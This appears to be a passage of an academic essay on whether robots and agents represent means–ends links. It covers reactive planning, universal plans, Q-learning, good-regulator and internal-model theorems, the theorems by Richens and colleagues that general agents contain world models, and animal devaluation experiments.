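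If the robot is standing at the button with the door closed, the search can stop, and the plan is to press, drive and dock. STRIPS, which is slightly more flexible, compares the goal with the present facts, looks for an action whose add list would remove a difference between them, and makes that action's precondition the next goal.

Nilsson and Fikes traced an example by hand, since the program was not yet finished. The robot is at place *a*, box B is at *b* and box C is at *c*. The goal is to have B at *k* and C anywhere except *c*. STRIPS first plans to go to *c* and push C away, leaving the destination blank. Next it plans to push B, which requires the robot to be at *b*, so it fills in the blank with *b*. Pushing C out of the way then also brings the robot to B. (Nothing in the description prevents two boxes from being in the same place.) The planner could find this shortcut without anyone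 having thought of it in advance, because its entry for pushing records where both the robot and the box end up.

### Compiling the answer

The backward search produced a list of conditions, each paired with an action. Those pairs are already enough to control a robot:

1. Charged: do nothing.
2. At the charger: dock.
3. At the button, door open: drive.
4. At the button, door closed: press.
5. Anything else: follow the wall.

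The robot goes down the list and takes the action paired with the first condition that is true. The conditions come directly from the search, but the list no longer includes the column showing what each action makes true.

This is a small **teleo-reactive program**, a format Nilsson proposed in 1994 in *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control*. The robot checks all the conditions continuously and keeps up an action, such as driving, only while that action's condition is the first true one on the list. The programmer writes the list backwards from the goal, so that every action normally brings about the condition of some rule higher up. Nilsson called this the *regression property*. If the list also covers every situation, the robot is certain to reach the goal as long as its sensing and actions don't fail. Occasional failures only delay it, and the robot skips any step whose result has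 already come about by chance.

In Nilsson's preliminary experiments, simulated robots built structures out of bars. A robot stayed idle while its structure was complete and went back to work when something damaged the structure, so the list served a maintenance goal without any extra rule. If another robot had done part of the job, the first robot continued from there. Nilsson also ran programs for following walls and corridors on a real robot, which coped with large sensor errors and with people sharing the hallways. He found it fairly easy to translate examples of Brooks's layered reflexes into the same format. The actions that Shakey's planner put in sequence were also small sets of rules much like these.

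Here a person still does the backward reasoning. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, used a planner to do it instead. The planner takes a set of operators and a goal condition, but no starting situation. Since it can't predict what will happen, it works out a reaction for each anticipated situation. Schoppers called the result a *universal plan* and suggested viewing it as a compact form of every ordinary plan for that goal. The robot carries out different parts of the plan depending on what happens around it, including sabotage.

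A designer can also prove what the states of a robot's circuitry mean, even though the robot stores no sentences. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Probable Epistemic Properties*, defined knowledge by how a machine's state correlates with its environment. Roughly, a machine in a given state knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation where the machine could be in that state. Suppose one wire in the battery robot carries a signal only when the door is open. By this definition, the robot knows that the door is open while the signal is on. Rosenschein and Kaelbling called such machines *situated automata* and wrote a language, Rex, for constructing them. Kaelbling later added a notation in which a programmer writes rules for reducing goals to simpler goals ("to be charged, get to the charger, then dock"). A compiler follows the rules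 down to basic actions and produces a circuit. The compiler does all the symbolic handling of goals before the robot starts moving.

### How large is the list?

Five rules are enough for the battery robot because only a few features of its situation matter. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Ginsberg argued that so few rules would not be enough in more interesting surroundings. If a robot has *n* yes-or-no sensors and every combination of readings is possible, there are 2ⁿ situations, and a universal plan must give an action for each. Thirty sensors give about 1.07 billion situations. At one byte per entry, the plan would take up about a gigabyte, which a phone can now hold, but each additional sensor doubles the size. Sixty sensors would need more than a billion billion entries.

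A circuit might be much smaller than a table, so Ginsberg counted circuits too. Even if the robot only has to decide whether to act, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible plans for *n* sensors. At most 16*ᵍ*(*g* + *n*)²*ᵍ*⁺¹ circuits have *g* gates, because each gate is one of 16 types and each connection has *g* + *n* possible sources. For there to be a circuit for every plan, *g* has to grow roughly as fast as 2ⁿ. The formula gives about 20 million gates for 30 sensors and about 10 million billion for 60.

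David Chapman, who had built robot-like programs that act without plans, replied that this argument counts *arbitrary* plans. By the same reasoning, vision would be impossible, since an arbitrary function of a million pixels would also need an absurdly large circuit. Real tasks have regularities that a designer can exploit. Chapman (1989) supported this in *Penguins Can Make Cake* with a program called Blockhead. Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", a task with at least 9! (362,880) starting arrangements. Blockhead copied a stack in a world of 45 blocks, with about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and its central circuit had 152 gates.

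Blockhead can do this because it looks at very little at any one time. It keeps track of blocks with a few visual markers. The first stays on the block to copy next. The second goes to a loose block with the same letter, and the third moves from there to the top of whatever is piled on it. If the second and third markers are on different blocks, Blockhead moves the top block to the table and checks again. Once the block it needs is clear, Blockhead adds it to the new stack and moves the first marker up by one. It never distinguishes between the different ways the other blocks could be arranged, since these don't affect the next move. When Chapman designed the routine, he used the fact that clearing a block makes it possible to lift it, but the circuit does not represent that fact.

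The count of 152 gates leaves out the visual system, which does much of the processing. Ginsberg had complained that an earlier solution to the fruitcake problem relied on sensors made specially for that problem. Chapman's visual operations are more general, except for letter recognition, but his program took the blocks' positions directly from the simulation instead of from an image. A realistic visual system would be far bigger, but it still wouldn't grow with the number of arrangements. Blockhead therefore seems to be a good answer to the claim that handling many situations always requires a huge circuit.

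It doesn't show that every task has a short list. Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, proved that some fairly simple planning problems almost certainly don't. They translated a family of logic puzzles into planning problems. Some actions set a variable to true or false, and others tick off a clause that the setting satisfies. No action ever undoes another, and even the longest solutions are of moderate length. A universal plan that was both small and fast, and that always reached the goal when it was reachable, would solve all puzzles of a given size quickly. That would make a large part of the accepted hierarchy of problem difficulty collapse, which few computer scientists believe will happen. (Here "small" and "fast" mean growing no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.)

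Jonsson and Backstrom also showed that giving up either requirement makes the problem easy. With an enormous table, the robot can answer quickly. It can instead save memory by running a complete planner at every step, carrying out the first action of the shortest plan and discarding the rest, but this may take very long, and the robot must again contain the operators. Jonsson and Backstrom also cite Bart Selman's result that small universal plans almost certainly can't always find the *shortest* solution, even with blocks. This doesn't conflict with Blockhead, which copies the stack without trying to save moves.

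Ginsberg also had a less mathematical reason for doubt. Schoppers had imagined a baby who keeps knocking the robot's blocks over. Ginsberg pointed out that a person who had put the first block back twice would try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. A designer seems unlikely to have a rule ready for that last option, but someone who knows what bathrooms and locks do can think of it on the spot.

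The two sides disagreed less than their articles' titles suggest. Ginsberg accepted that one can plan in advance for all the reasonably likely situations, and objected only to planning for every possible one. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described universal plans as stored reactions to *classes* of situations, which use more memory to save time. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, agreed with both critics in distinguishing plans that cover every situation from stored results of earlier planning that cover only some.

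Nilsson's programs reduce the size in another way, by leaving blanks in the rules. His rules for going to a place work for any place, because the robot fills in the coordinates when it needs them and builds only the circuitry for that trip. He also suggested that a planner could add rules to the list whenever none of the existing conditions was true. Such a robot would plan only when its rules didn't cover the situation, which seems the most sensible design for an office where builders keep moving things.

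### Learning the answer from reward

Trial and error can produce a similar list without anybody reasoning backwards. In the common method called Q-learning, the robot keeps a score *Q* for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every attempt:

new *Q* = *Q* + α × (*r* + γ × *V*′ − *Q*)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *V*′ is the highest score available in the situation that follows. The learning rate α sets how far each attempt moves the score. The discount γ makes later rewards count for less. In this example, α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9. Docking earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip, and nothing else earns a reward.

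All the scores start at zero. On the first successful trip, only docking gains, going from 0 to 0.1. On the second, driving gains a little (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009), because it led to a situation that now has a score. Pressing gains nothing until the third trip, when it rises to 0.00081. The value moves backwards from the goal one step at a time, much as the planner's search does, but over many trips. The scores settle when each equals its target:

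- dock: 1
- drive: 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- press: 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Each adjustment makes use of a means-ends link for a moment. The robot was at a closed door, it pressed, and the next observation was an open door. The formula takes the score of that next situation and discards everything else about it. After a thousand trips the robot has seen the button open the door a thousand times, and what it has kept is 0.81. (Larger networks trained on reward may keep more than this, and some seem to learn to plan.)

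Now suppose an electrician disconnects the button and connects another one beside it. The robot presses the old button, gets no reward and is still standing at a closed door. The best score available there is the score for pressing the old button, which we can call *q*. The formula gives:

new *q* = *q* + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9*q* − *q*) = 0.99*q*

Each failed press therefore lowers the score by only 1 per cent. After *n* presses the score is 0.81 × 0.99ⁿ, which halves at *n* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 68.97, so it falls just below 0.405 on the 69th press. The score falls this slowly because the robot rates the result of a press by how promising its new situation looks, and the situation looks promising only because of the old score for pressing. If a failed press ended the trip instead, the score would fall by 10 per cent each time and halve after seven presses.

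The old button's score keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and the new button's score starts at zero, so a robot that always chose the button with the highest score would never try the new one. It has to make some choices at random. The first success with the new button raises its score to 0.081, since the open door behind it is still worth 0.9. If the old button has failed 69 times by then, its score is 0.40, and the new button needs seven successes in total to overtake it, with a score of 0.42.

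The planner, as before, needs only one edited line. This slightly overstates its advantage, since someone has to notice the change and make the edit. Until then, the planner might keep making the same useless plan. A technician could also edit the learned scores by hand, which is easy when there are only a few. But if the robot keeps separate scores for each battery reading from 0 to 24, there are 25 scores for the old button, while the planner still has one line to change. Each score needs its own 69 failures to halve, or 1,725 in all.

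### Whose representation is it?

The link from button to door was in the designer's analysis or the compiler's input for the compiled rules, and in the training history for the learned scores. In both cases the robot stores only the result. One can reasonably ask whether that result still counts as the robot's own representation of the link.

Arguably, the rules implicitly represent that pressing the button opens the door. The rule "at the button, door closed: press" is there because pressing opens the door, and with different wiring the compiler would have produced a different rule. A reader who knows that a list has the regression property can also infer that pressing must bring about the condition of a rule higher up, and "door open" is the obvious candidate. The learned scores seem to contain a fainter implicit representation. A settled score of 0.81 means that pressing leads to a situation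 worth 0.9, and in this tiny example only the open door is worth that much. With hundreds of situations worth 0.9, the scores would no longer identify which one follows.

The case against saying that the robot represents the link between means and end starts from the fact that the reader had to supply knowledge of what the actions do. The regression property comes from how somebody wrote the list, and the robot has no access to it. Nilsson noted that a program could check a list for this property if it had a model of the actions' effects, which the list leaves out. A locksmith can work out the inside of a lock from its key, and the key has its shape because of the lock, but few people would say that the key represents the lock to itself. The robot is in much the same position, since it can use the link only to press at the right moment.

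Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition works well for states such as the door being open, but it doesn't settle the matter here. If the button opens the door in every situation we count as possible, then the robot "knows" this in every state it could be in, and by the same definition a brick knows it too. If we also count situations in which an electrician has changed the wiring, then the robot doesn't know it, because its state when it first arrives at the button is the same whether or not the wiring has been changed. In both cases, the definition gives the same answer whether or not the robot has the press rule.

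The argument against seems stronger to me on what the robot will do after a change, and the argument for seems stronger on what an engineer could learn by examining it. The answer also depends on what counts as part of the robot. Nilsson's real robot took its commands by radio from a Macintosh computer. If that computer had also held the operators and recompiled the rules every night, a new entry about the button would have changed the robot's behaviour by morning. An engineer could then have printed out the link between means and end from the computer, but would not have found it in the machine in the corridor.

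## Do mathematical theorems show that a capable agent must contain a model?

Several theorems seem to imply that the machine in the corridor must contain the link between means and end if it is good enough at its job. The oldest dates from 1970 and the latest from 2026. The word "model" has a different meaning in each, and only some of these meanings include what an action leads to.

### The good regulator theorem

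In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby put their conclusion in the title of a paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep the outcome steady. Theirs counts as good if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible, which roughly means that the outcome varies as little as it can. (Entropy takes no account of whether the outcome is a pleasant one. A heater that reliably holds a bedroom at 40 degrees does as well as one that holds it at 20.)

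Suppose a valve controls the flow into a tank, and the water pressure is either high or low. At high pressure, settings 1 and 2 both give the usual flow, while at low pressure only setting 3 does. A regulator that always uses setting 1 at high pressure does no better than one that picks randomly between 1 and 2. Conant and Ashby left the random regulator out of their theorem because they considered it "unnecessarily complex". Their theorem covers only regulators with one fixed action for each state, and they call this mapping from states to actions a model.

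The title therefore overstates what was proved. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem covers only some good regulators, as John Baez and John Wentworth had already noted in blog posts. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) also object to the theorem's use of the word "model". In their reading, the proof only establishes that the regulator has a deterministic policy, which might take the same action in every state. For example, if one valve setting worked at both pressures, a valve stuck at that setting would count as a model of the water supply.

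A mapping from states to actions, like the battery robot's reflex rules, is only a policy and need not predict what any action leads to. Conant and Ashby's theorem gives little support to their conclusion that engineers might as well begin every regulator by building a model.

### The internal model principle

Six years later, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved a stronger result for a narrower class of machines, which control engineers call the *internal model principle*. Roughly, a controller that completely cancels a certain kind of disturbance must contain something that behaves like the source of the disturbance. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, set out the assumptions behind a later version by Hepburn and Wonham. It divides the world into an environment, which produces disturbances, a plant, which has to stay on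 target, and a controller, which reads the plant and acts on it. There are four assumptions:

1. The environment runs by itself, and neither the plant nor the controller can influence it.
2. From any starting point, the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays in them.
3. Once the system is there, changes in the controller's state no longer depend on what it reads.
4. Once the system is there, each state of the environment goes with exactly one state of the whole.

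Under these assumptions, the environment's state fixes the controller's state, and the two change in step. That is all "model" means here.

The heater that adds up its past error seems to be a simple case, although Baltieri and colleagues don't work through one. The outdoor air is the environment and the room is the plant. Once the room is at 20 degrees, the running total stands at 20 minus the outdoor temperature, so anyone who knows how the heater works can read the outdoor temperature off it. And because a constant disturbance does nothing except stay the same, a number that stays the same is a complete model of it. (Strictly, the heater only gets closer and closer to 20 degrees, whereas the second assumption requires it to arrive.)

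The principle requires more of the controller when the disturbance changes. Suppose the outdoor temperature alternates every hour between 5 and −5, and the room must stay at exactly 20. The heater must then alternate between 1,500 and 2,500 watts. Because the error is always zero, the thermometer reading can't trigger the switch. Some part of the controller must therefore alternate by itself in the same rhythm, which a plain running total can't do.

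Even this more elaborate heater does not represent a link between means and ends. The total corresponds to the current outdoor temperature. The alternating part also predicts how that temperature will change, but not how heating affects a room.

Baltieri and colleagues consider the last two assumptions strong. Many controllers violate the third because they have to keep responding to their readings, as any controller must if it has to keep a noisy system within a margin around the target. They find it hard to justify the fourth. Without it, one can still show that the controller models something, but what it models is the whole system, including the controller itself. They also stress that the map between the two systems is part of the engineer's description and not a mechanism used inside the controller.

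### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues keep the claim that every good regulator has a model, but change what it means to have one. They define the **good set** as every combination of agent state and environment state that counts as success. A **regulating set** is a non-empty part of the good set that the system never leaves once it is inside. An agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists.

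For example, a thermostat might have two states, "on" and "off". Each minute, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The thermostat switches off when it reads 24 or more and switches on when it reads 20 or less. The good set is every combination of state and temperature in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. One regulating set consists of "on" with the room at 20, 21, 22 or 23, and "off" with the room at 21, 22, 23 or 24. From any of these combinations, the temperature keeps moving up and down between 20 and 24.

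An observer can now attribute beliefs to the thermostat. When it is on, it "believes" that the room is at 20 to 23 degrees, because those are the temperatures that go with "on" in the regulating set. These beliefs also change sensibly. If the room was at 20 to 23 and the heater has run for a minute, the room must be at 21 to 24. If the sensor then reads 24, a perfect reasoner would conclude that the room is at exactly 24, but the thermostat switches to "off", which stands for the vaguer belief "21 to 24". Virgo and colleagues allow this, since an agent may forget details as long as it doesn't rule out anything that might be true.

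They prove that every regulating set gives beliefs that change consistently with the agent's actions and readings, and according to which the goal is always met. The reverse also holds, so an agent is a good regulator exactly when it can be interpreted as having such beliefs. The proof is short because the beliefs are the regulating set itself, grouped by the agent's states.

The beliefs depend on the observer's choices. The observer first decides what counts as the agent and what its goal is, then picks a regulating set. The thermostat also has a larger regulating set, with "on" at 19 to 24 and "off" at 20 to 25, and an observer who picks it will say that the same thermostat, in the same state, believes something vaguer. Virgo and colleagues compare this to Dennett's intentional stance, and like Dennett they insist that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real.

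Some of these models are also trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so it always has the same belief, that the world is in one of the states in which things are going well. Under the theorem, this counts as a model. Virgo and colleagues put a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other extreme. Beer's evolved agents, which caught circles and avoided diamonds, lie in between. Because trivial models count, Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's advice to build the model first.

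The theorem does involve a full world model, including actions and their results, but the observer supplied it. The observer used the fact that heating warms the room to work out how the beliefs should change. The thermostat's two states stand only for ranges of temperature.

### Asking a policy either-or questions

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved a theorem about the kind of model at issue here. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, the chances that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. They claim that anyone can calculate these chances from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent, without looking inside it.

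The agent in the theorem is *goal-conditioned*, meaning it takes a goal as an input and chooses its actions accordingly. The simplest goals are for a condition to hold now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these, and a goal's **depth**, *n*, is the number of sub-goals in its sequence. If a goal offers alternatives ("do this sequence or that one"), its depth is that of the longest sequence. The **failure rate**, δ, is the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of achieving a goal may fall short of the best possible policy's. If the best policy would achieve a goal 60 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must achieve it at least 45 per cent of the time. The theorem requires the agent to stay within this limit for goals up to depth *n*.

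The environment must also have finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent, and transition probabilities that never change. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and it must be deterministic, meaning it always makes the same choice given the same goal and history.

Suppose the button in the office building has become unreliable and opens the door on 7 presses out of 10. The door closes again after each attempt. A questioner who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a choice of two tasks:

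- start by turning left, then press ten times and have the door open at most *k* times; or
- start by turning right, then press ten times and have the door open more than *k* times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so its only real decision is which way to turn first. The best choice depends on *k*:

| *k* | Chance of at most *k* openings | Chance of more than *k* | Best first move |
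|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The questioner asks about each value of *k* in turn and notes only the first move. A robot that always chooses well switches from right to left at *k* = 7. The questioner can then divide 7 by the ten presses to get 0.7, the true probability, without anyone pressing the button or watching the door.

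In general, the robot switches at the median number of openings, which is never far from the average. A less competent robot may switch at a different number. With a failure rate of 0.5, it may turn the wrong way whenever the worse option is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one, so it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, giving an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8.

Each press adds two sub-goals (press, then get the required outcome) and the first turn adds one, so ten presses make a goal of depth 21. Writing *p* for the true probability, Richens and colleagues prove that

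error ≤ √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0, the top of the fraction is 0.5. The error is then at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1 at depth 51 and √(0.5/5,000) = 0.01 at depth 5,001, so cutting the maximum error tenfold takes about a hundred times the depth. A failure rate of 0.75 doubles the maximum error at depth 51 to 0.2, but if the agent keeps to that failure rate up to depth 201, the maximum falls back to 0.1. Richens and colleagues conclude that even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it keeps a fixed failure rate on very long tasks.

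When *p* is 0 or 1, the bound is zero, so the estimate is exact for a button that always works. But if the door jams on one press in a hundred, the error at depth 51 can be as much as 0.02, twice the true value. The agent may then have no information about jamming, even though rare failures are often what an engineer most wants to know about.

### A test with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure on a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. They generated the transition probabilities at random and gave each action in each state at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. They then used the procedure to test the agents with either-or questions, with maximum depths from 10 to 600.

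With 500 steps of experience, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 at depth 10 and levelled off at about 0.155. With 10,000 steps, it fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.031 at depth 200, and deeper questions brought no further improvement. Most of the remaining error presumably came from the agents' own limited knowledge, since 500 steps spread over 100 combinations of state and action give an average of only five observations of each.

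All the agents failed completely on some goals, so none met the theorem's condition for any failure rate below 1. The procedure still worked fairly well because their *average* failure rate was low. This is encouraging for its use on real agents, which will also fail on some goals.

But every agent in the test was model-based, meaning that it estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and then planned with them. The procedure used only the agents' choices, so the test was fair as a check of whether it can recover a model that is there. The test gives no evidence about whether an agent trained with model-free methods would have a model, so that part of the claim depends on the proof alone.

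### Agents that seek only immediate results

A second theorem in the same paper shows that the first result does not extend to agents that pursue only goals for the next step, which Richens and colleagues call *myopic*. Even if such an agent chooses perfectly for every immediate goal, one cannot infer any bounds on the transition probabilities from its choices.

Suppose the robot always presses the button when asked to have the door open at the next step. The questioner can infer that no other action is more likely to open the door. Pressing might work every time, half the time, or never, as long as nothing else works better. A list of the best action for each immediate goal is enough to make the robot perfect in this sense, and the list doesn't include how likely each action is to work.

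The longer questions avoid this problem by making the agent compare two numbers of openings, which works like a set of scales with adjustable weights. A one-step question has nothing to adjust. The agent's choices are therefore informative about the effects of its actions because it has to weigh up sequences with several outcomes, not merely because it has goals.

Neither theorem applies to the reflex robot from the office. It pursues one result over several steps, so it is not myopic in this sense, and it accepts no other goals, so it is not general.

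### How far the result reaches

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to Brooks, and head one part of their discussion "No model-free path to general agents". The theorem counts against one hope that people took from Brooks's work, namely that a machine could learn to carry out almost any long instruction without taking in information about what its actions do. It does not count against the robots Brooks built, such as Herbert, which collected cans and did not take instructions. The trial-and-error robot with its table of cached values also falls outside the theorem, because those values serve a single goal.

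An office also differs from the theorem's environment in that the charger is out of sight behind a door, builders move the buttons, and a robot that falls down the stairs can't get back to where it was. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirement that the agent see everything. It also extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half.

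This condition is needed because a robot could answer every either-or question with a coin toss and then do its best at whichever task comes up. Its chances of success at the two tasks add up to 1, so on average it succeeds half the time. Always choosing the better task can't give a chance of success above 1, so the robot always achieves at least half of what is possible, yet its choices carry no information about the door. The claim that even a very high failure rate implies a model therefore depends on the agent not tossing coins. Cifuentes's bound is also looser than the original. For a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0 and goals of depth 51, it allows an error of about 0.18, while the original allows 0.1.

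The number of goals is another difficulty. Richens and colleagues state the theorem for every goal up to depth *n*, though they note that the proof uses only *n* of them. But each of these goals is very long. With 25 presses, one either-or question written out in full lists every possible order of successes and failures, or 2²⁵ (about 33.6 million) sequences. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives each are enough, and that the error then shrinks roughly in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*, which is faster than before.

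In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue against assuming a single failure rate for all goals. They prove that for any failure rate short of total failure, an imperfect agent that looks only at the present state will do worse on some goal, perhaps a very deep one. The general reason is that small disadvantages multiply. An agent that does 99 per cent as well as possible at each of 500 consecutive steps has less than 1 per cent of the best possible chance of completing them all. This doesn't contradict the original theorem, which fixes a maximum depth, but it makes the promise of unlimited accuracy at unlimited depth less interesting. The proof covers only agents without memory, which are at a disadvantage on long sequences anyway because they can't keep track of their progress.

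Lu and colleagues suggest checking one transition at a time for tasks that depend on a few critical steps, such as logging in to a website, where an agent can succeed while being quite wrong about everything else. For the battery robot, the critical step would be the button. Their procedure uses either-or questions about that step alone. For a probability of 0.5, *n* = 50 and no failures, the estimate is within about 0.01 of the truth. With a failure rate of 0.1, the possible error rises to about 0.04, and most of that remains however large *n* becomes. The procedure requires the true probability as an input, so an engineer can use it to grade what an agent's choices imply about the button, but not to find out how the button behaves.

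None of these extensions seems to cover a robot whose only task is one standing maintenance goal, such as keeping its battery above 20 per cent at all times. This is an "always" goal, and the goals in the theorem use only "now", "next" and "eventually". Richens and colleagues list "always" among the standard operators of the logic they use, but leave it out of their definition of a goal. That such a robot falls outside the theorem is an inference from the definitions, not something they discuss. One could approximate the maintenance goal for a while by requiring the battery to be above 20 per cent at each of the next few thousand steps, but that would still be one goal, and the proof needs an agent that can handle many.

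The internal model principle and the theorem by Virgo and colleagues do apply to maintenance goals. But the internal model principle requires a model only of the disturbance, and the beliefs that the other theorem attributes to a system may be trivial. So for the battery robot's basic task, none of these theorems requires the robot to represent the fact that the button opens the door.

### Recovering a model and using one

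Richens and colleagues state that they prove a model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent plans with it. Suppose engineers use a large computer to work out the best move for every goal and history, store the moves in a table, and put only the table in a robot. The robot would meet the theorem's conditions, and we could recover the button's reliability by asking it the either-or questions. But the robot would only look up moves, and no entry in the table would describe what pressing the button does.

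Such a table would be impossibly large in practice. To answer all those questions, a machine of realistic size would have to compute many of the answers, and predicting the results of actions is an obvious way to do so. A capable general agent therefore plausibly uses a model. But this argument, like the dispute between Ginsberg and Chapman, depends on how much fits into a machine, and the theorem does not mention size. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar distinction for reasoning in general, arguing that people who require a world model for reasoning confuse what a system knows with what it computes.

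The theorem establishes an implicit representation, but one much stronger than that in the five compiled rules, from which a reader can learn little about the door without already knowing what the actions do. Here, the questioner needs words for the states and actions and grounds for thinking the robot competent, but doesn't need to know beforehand what the actions do. Richens and colleagues point out that one can fit beliefs and desires from outside even to a policy that acts at random and has learned nothing. Their procedure differs from such fitting because it assumes that the robot actually succeeds at its goals, which is why it can recover the real probabilities.

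The assumption of competence can fail when the robot is wrong about its surroundings. If an electrician rewires the button overnight, the robot's answers the next morning will describe the old wiring, and it will no longer be competent in the sense the theorem requires. Richens and colleagues offer a variant for such cases, which assumes that the agent's choices are good by the standard of its own model. The same questions then recover that model, whether or not it is accurate. But this variant assumes that the agent has a model, so it can't also prove that the agent has one.

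### New goals and changed surroundings

In an earlier paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt showed that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently wide range of changes in its environment must have learned a *causal* model, one that includes what causes what. The 2025 theorem holds the environment fixed and varies the goals. Richens and colleagues explain that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

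Suppose that pressing a button always lights a lamp and opens a door at the same instant. The current might run through the lamp to the door's motor, so that lighting the lamp causes the door to open, or the motor might power the lamp. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, because pressing the button always leads to a state in which the lamp is lit and the door is open. A robot that knows only these probabilities can plan perfectly for any goal that involves the lamp, the door or both, and no either-or question of the kind in the 2025 theorem would reveal which way the current runs.

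Suppose somebody then removes the bulb. If the current reaches the motor through the lamp, the button no longer opens the door, and the robot should look for another way in. If the motor powers the lamp, the button still works. To choose correctly without trying the button first, the robot needs to know whether the motor depends on the lamp or the lamp depends on the motor.

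## Which experiments on behaviour can reveal whether a robot represents its means?

A robot that has watched somebody remove the bulb must decide what to do without having pressed the button since. Psychologists have put rats in a similar position since around 1980. They change one fact that bears on an action, give the animal no chance to practise the action afterwards, and then test whether the rat still does it.

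### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them a second kind whether they pressed or not. They then gave each rat an aversion to one of the foods by making the rat ill after it ate that food. This was the earned food for the experimental group and the free food for the control group. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but pressing produced nothing. In two experiments, rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food.

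Psychologists call this procedure **outcome devaluation**. It distinguishes a represented link from a habit because the illness followed eating rather than pressing the lever. If training had only strengthened a tendency to press at the sight of the lever, the illness would not have changed that tendency, and the two groups would have pressed equally often. To press less, a rat had to combine two things it had learned on separate occasions, that pressing produces this food and that this food is now unpleasant.

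The control group matters because illness might make any rat sluggish. Here both groups had been ill, and later tests confirmed that their aversions were about equally strong. The test was run without food because a rat that pressed and got food it now disliked could learn during the test to stop. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to the pellets pressed as much as healthy rats when no pellets came, which indicates a habit. Once the pellets returned, they pressed less than the healthy rats, so a test with food could have hidden the habit.

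Shea (2008) takes an *immediate* and strong response to devaluation as the sign of an encoded link between action and outcome. A habit can also adjust, but only after considerable experience without the reward.

### Breaking the link

One can instead leave the food as good as ever and make pressing irrelevant to getting it, which psychologists call **contingency degradation**. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* describes a typical method. The experimenters divided each session into one-second periods, and a rat's first press in a period had a 1-in-20 chance of producing a pellet. They then added free pellets, with the same 1-in-20 chance in every second without a press. The usual measure of the link is the chance of food with a press minus the chance without one:

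- before: 0.05 − 0 = 0.05
- after: 0.05 − 0.05 = 0

When free pellets are added, presses still earn pellets as often as before, so reward keeps strengthening a pressing habit. An animal that represents what pressing contributes has no reason to continue. But free food also fills the animal up, which could reduce pressing by itself. The experiments in *Controlling one's world*, on primates working for juice, control for this by giving a different juice for free in the comparison sessions. The animals drink just as much in those sessions, but the link between the action and the juice it earns stays intact.

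In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) went further and made responding counterproductive. In their first experiment, 50 students learned that pressing a key earned coins 60 per cent of the time and that not pressing earned nothing. Later, not pressing earned coins 90 per cent of the time. The students went from 0.88 to 0.36 presses per second on a moderately practised key, and from 0.90 to 0.38 on a key with four times as much practice. So the extra practice had not produced a detectable habit.

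But the students saw coins arriving during the test, so their adjustment shows that they could learn a new link quickly, not necessarily that they could use one they already had. Molinero and colleagues also cite rats with certain kinds of brain damage that ignore a degraded contingency but still respond to devaluation. The two procedures may therefore detect somewhat different abilities, and passing one doesn't guarantee passing the other.

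### A chain of two actions

The battery robot needs several actions to charge, and chains of actions are more complicated than single presses. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar solution. Half the rats received a nausea-inducing injection straight after tasting the sugar, and the rest received it six hours later, too late to produce an aversion.

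In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats with the aversion performed the action nearer to the sugar less often than the other rats did, but they performed the earlier action just as often. In a second experiment, all the rats fell ill straight after the sugar, and half of them then had a chance to taste it again. The rats given this chance also performed the earlier action less often, although they had not practised it in the meantime.

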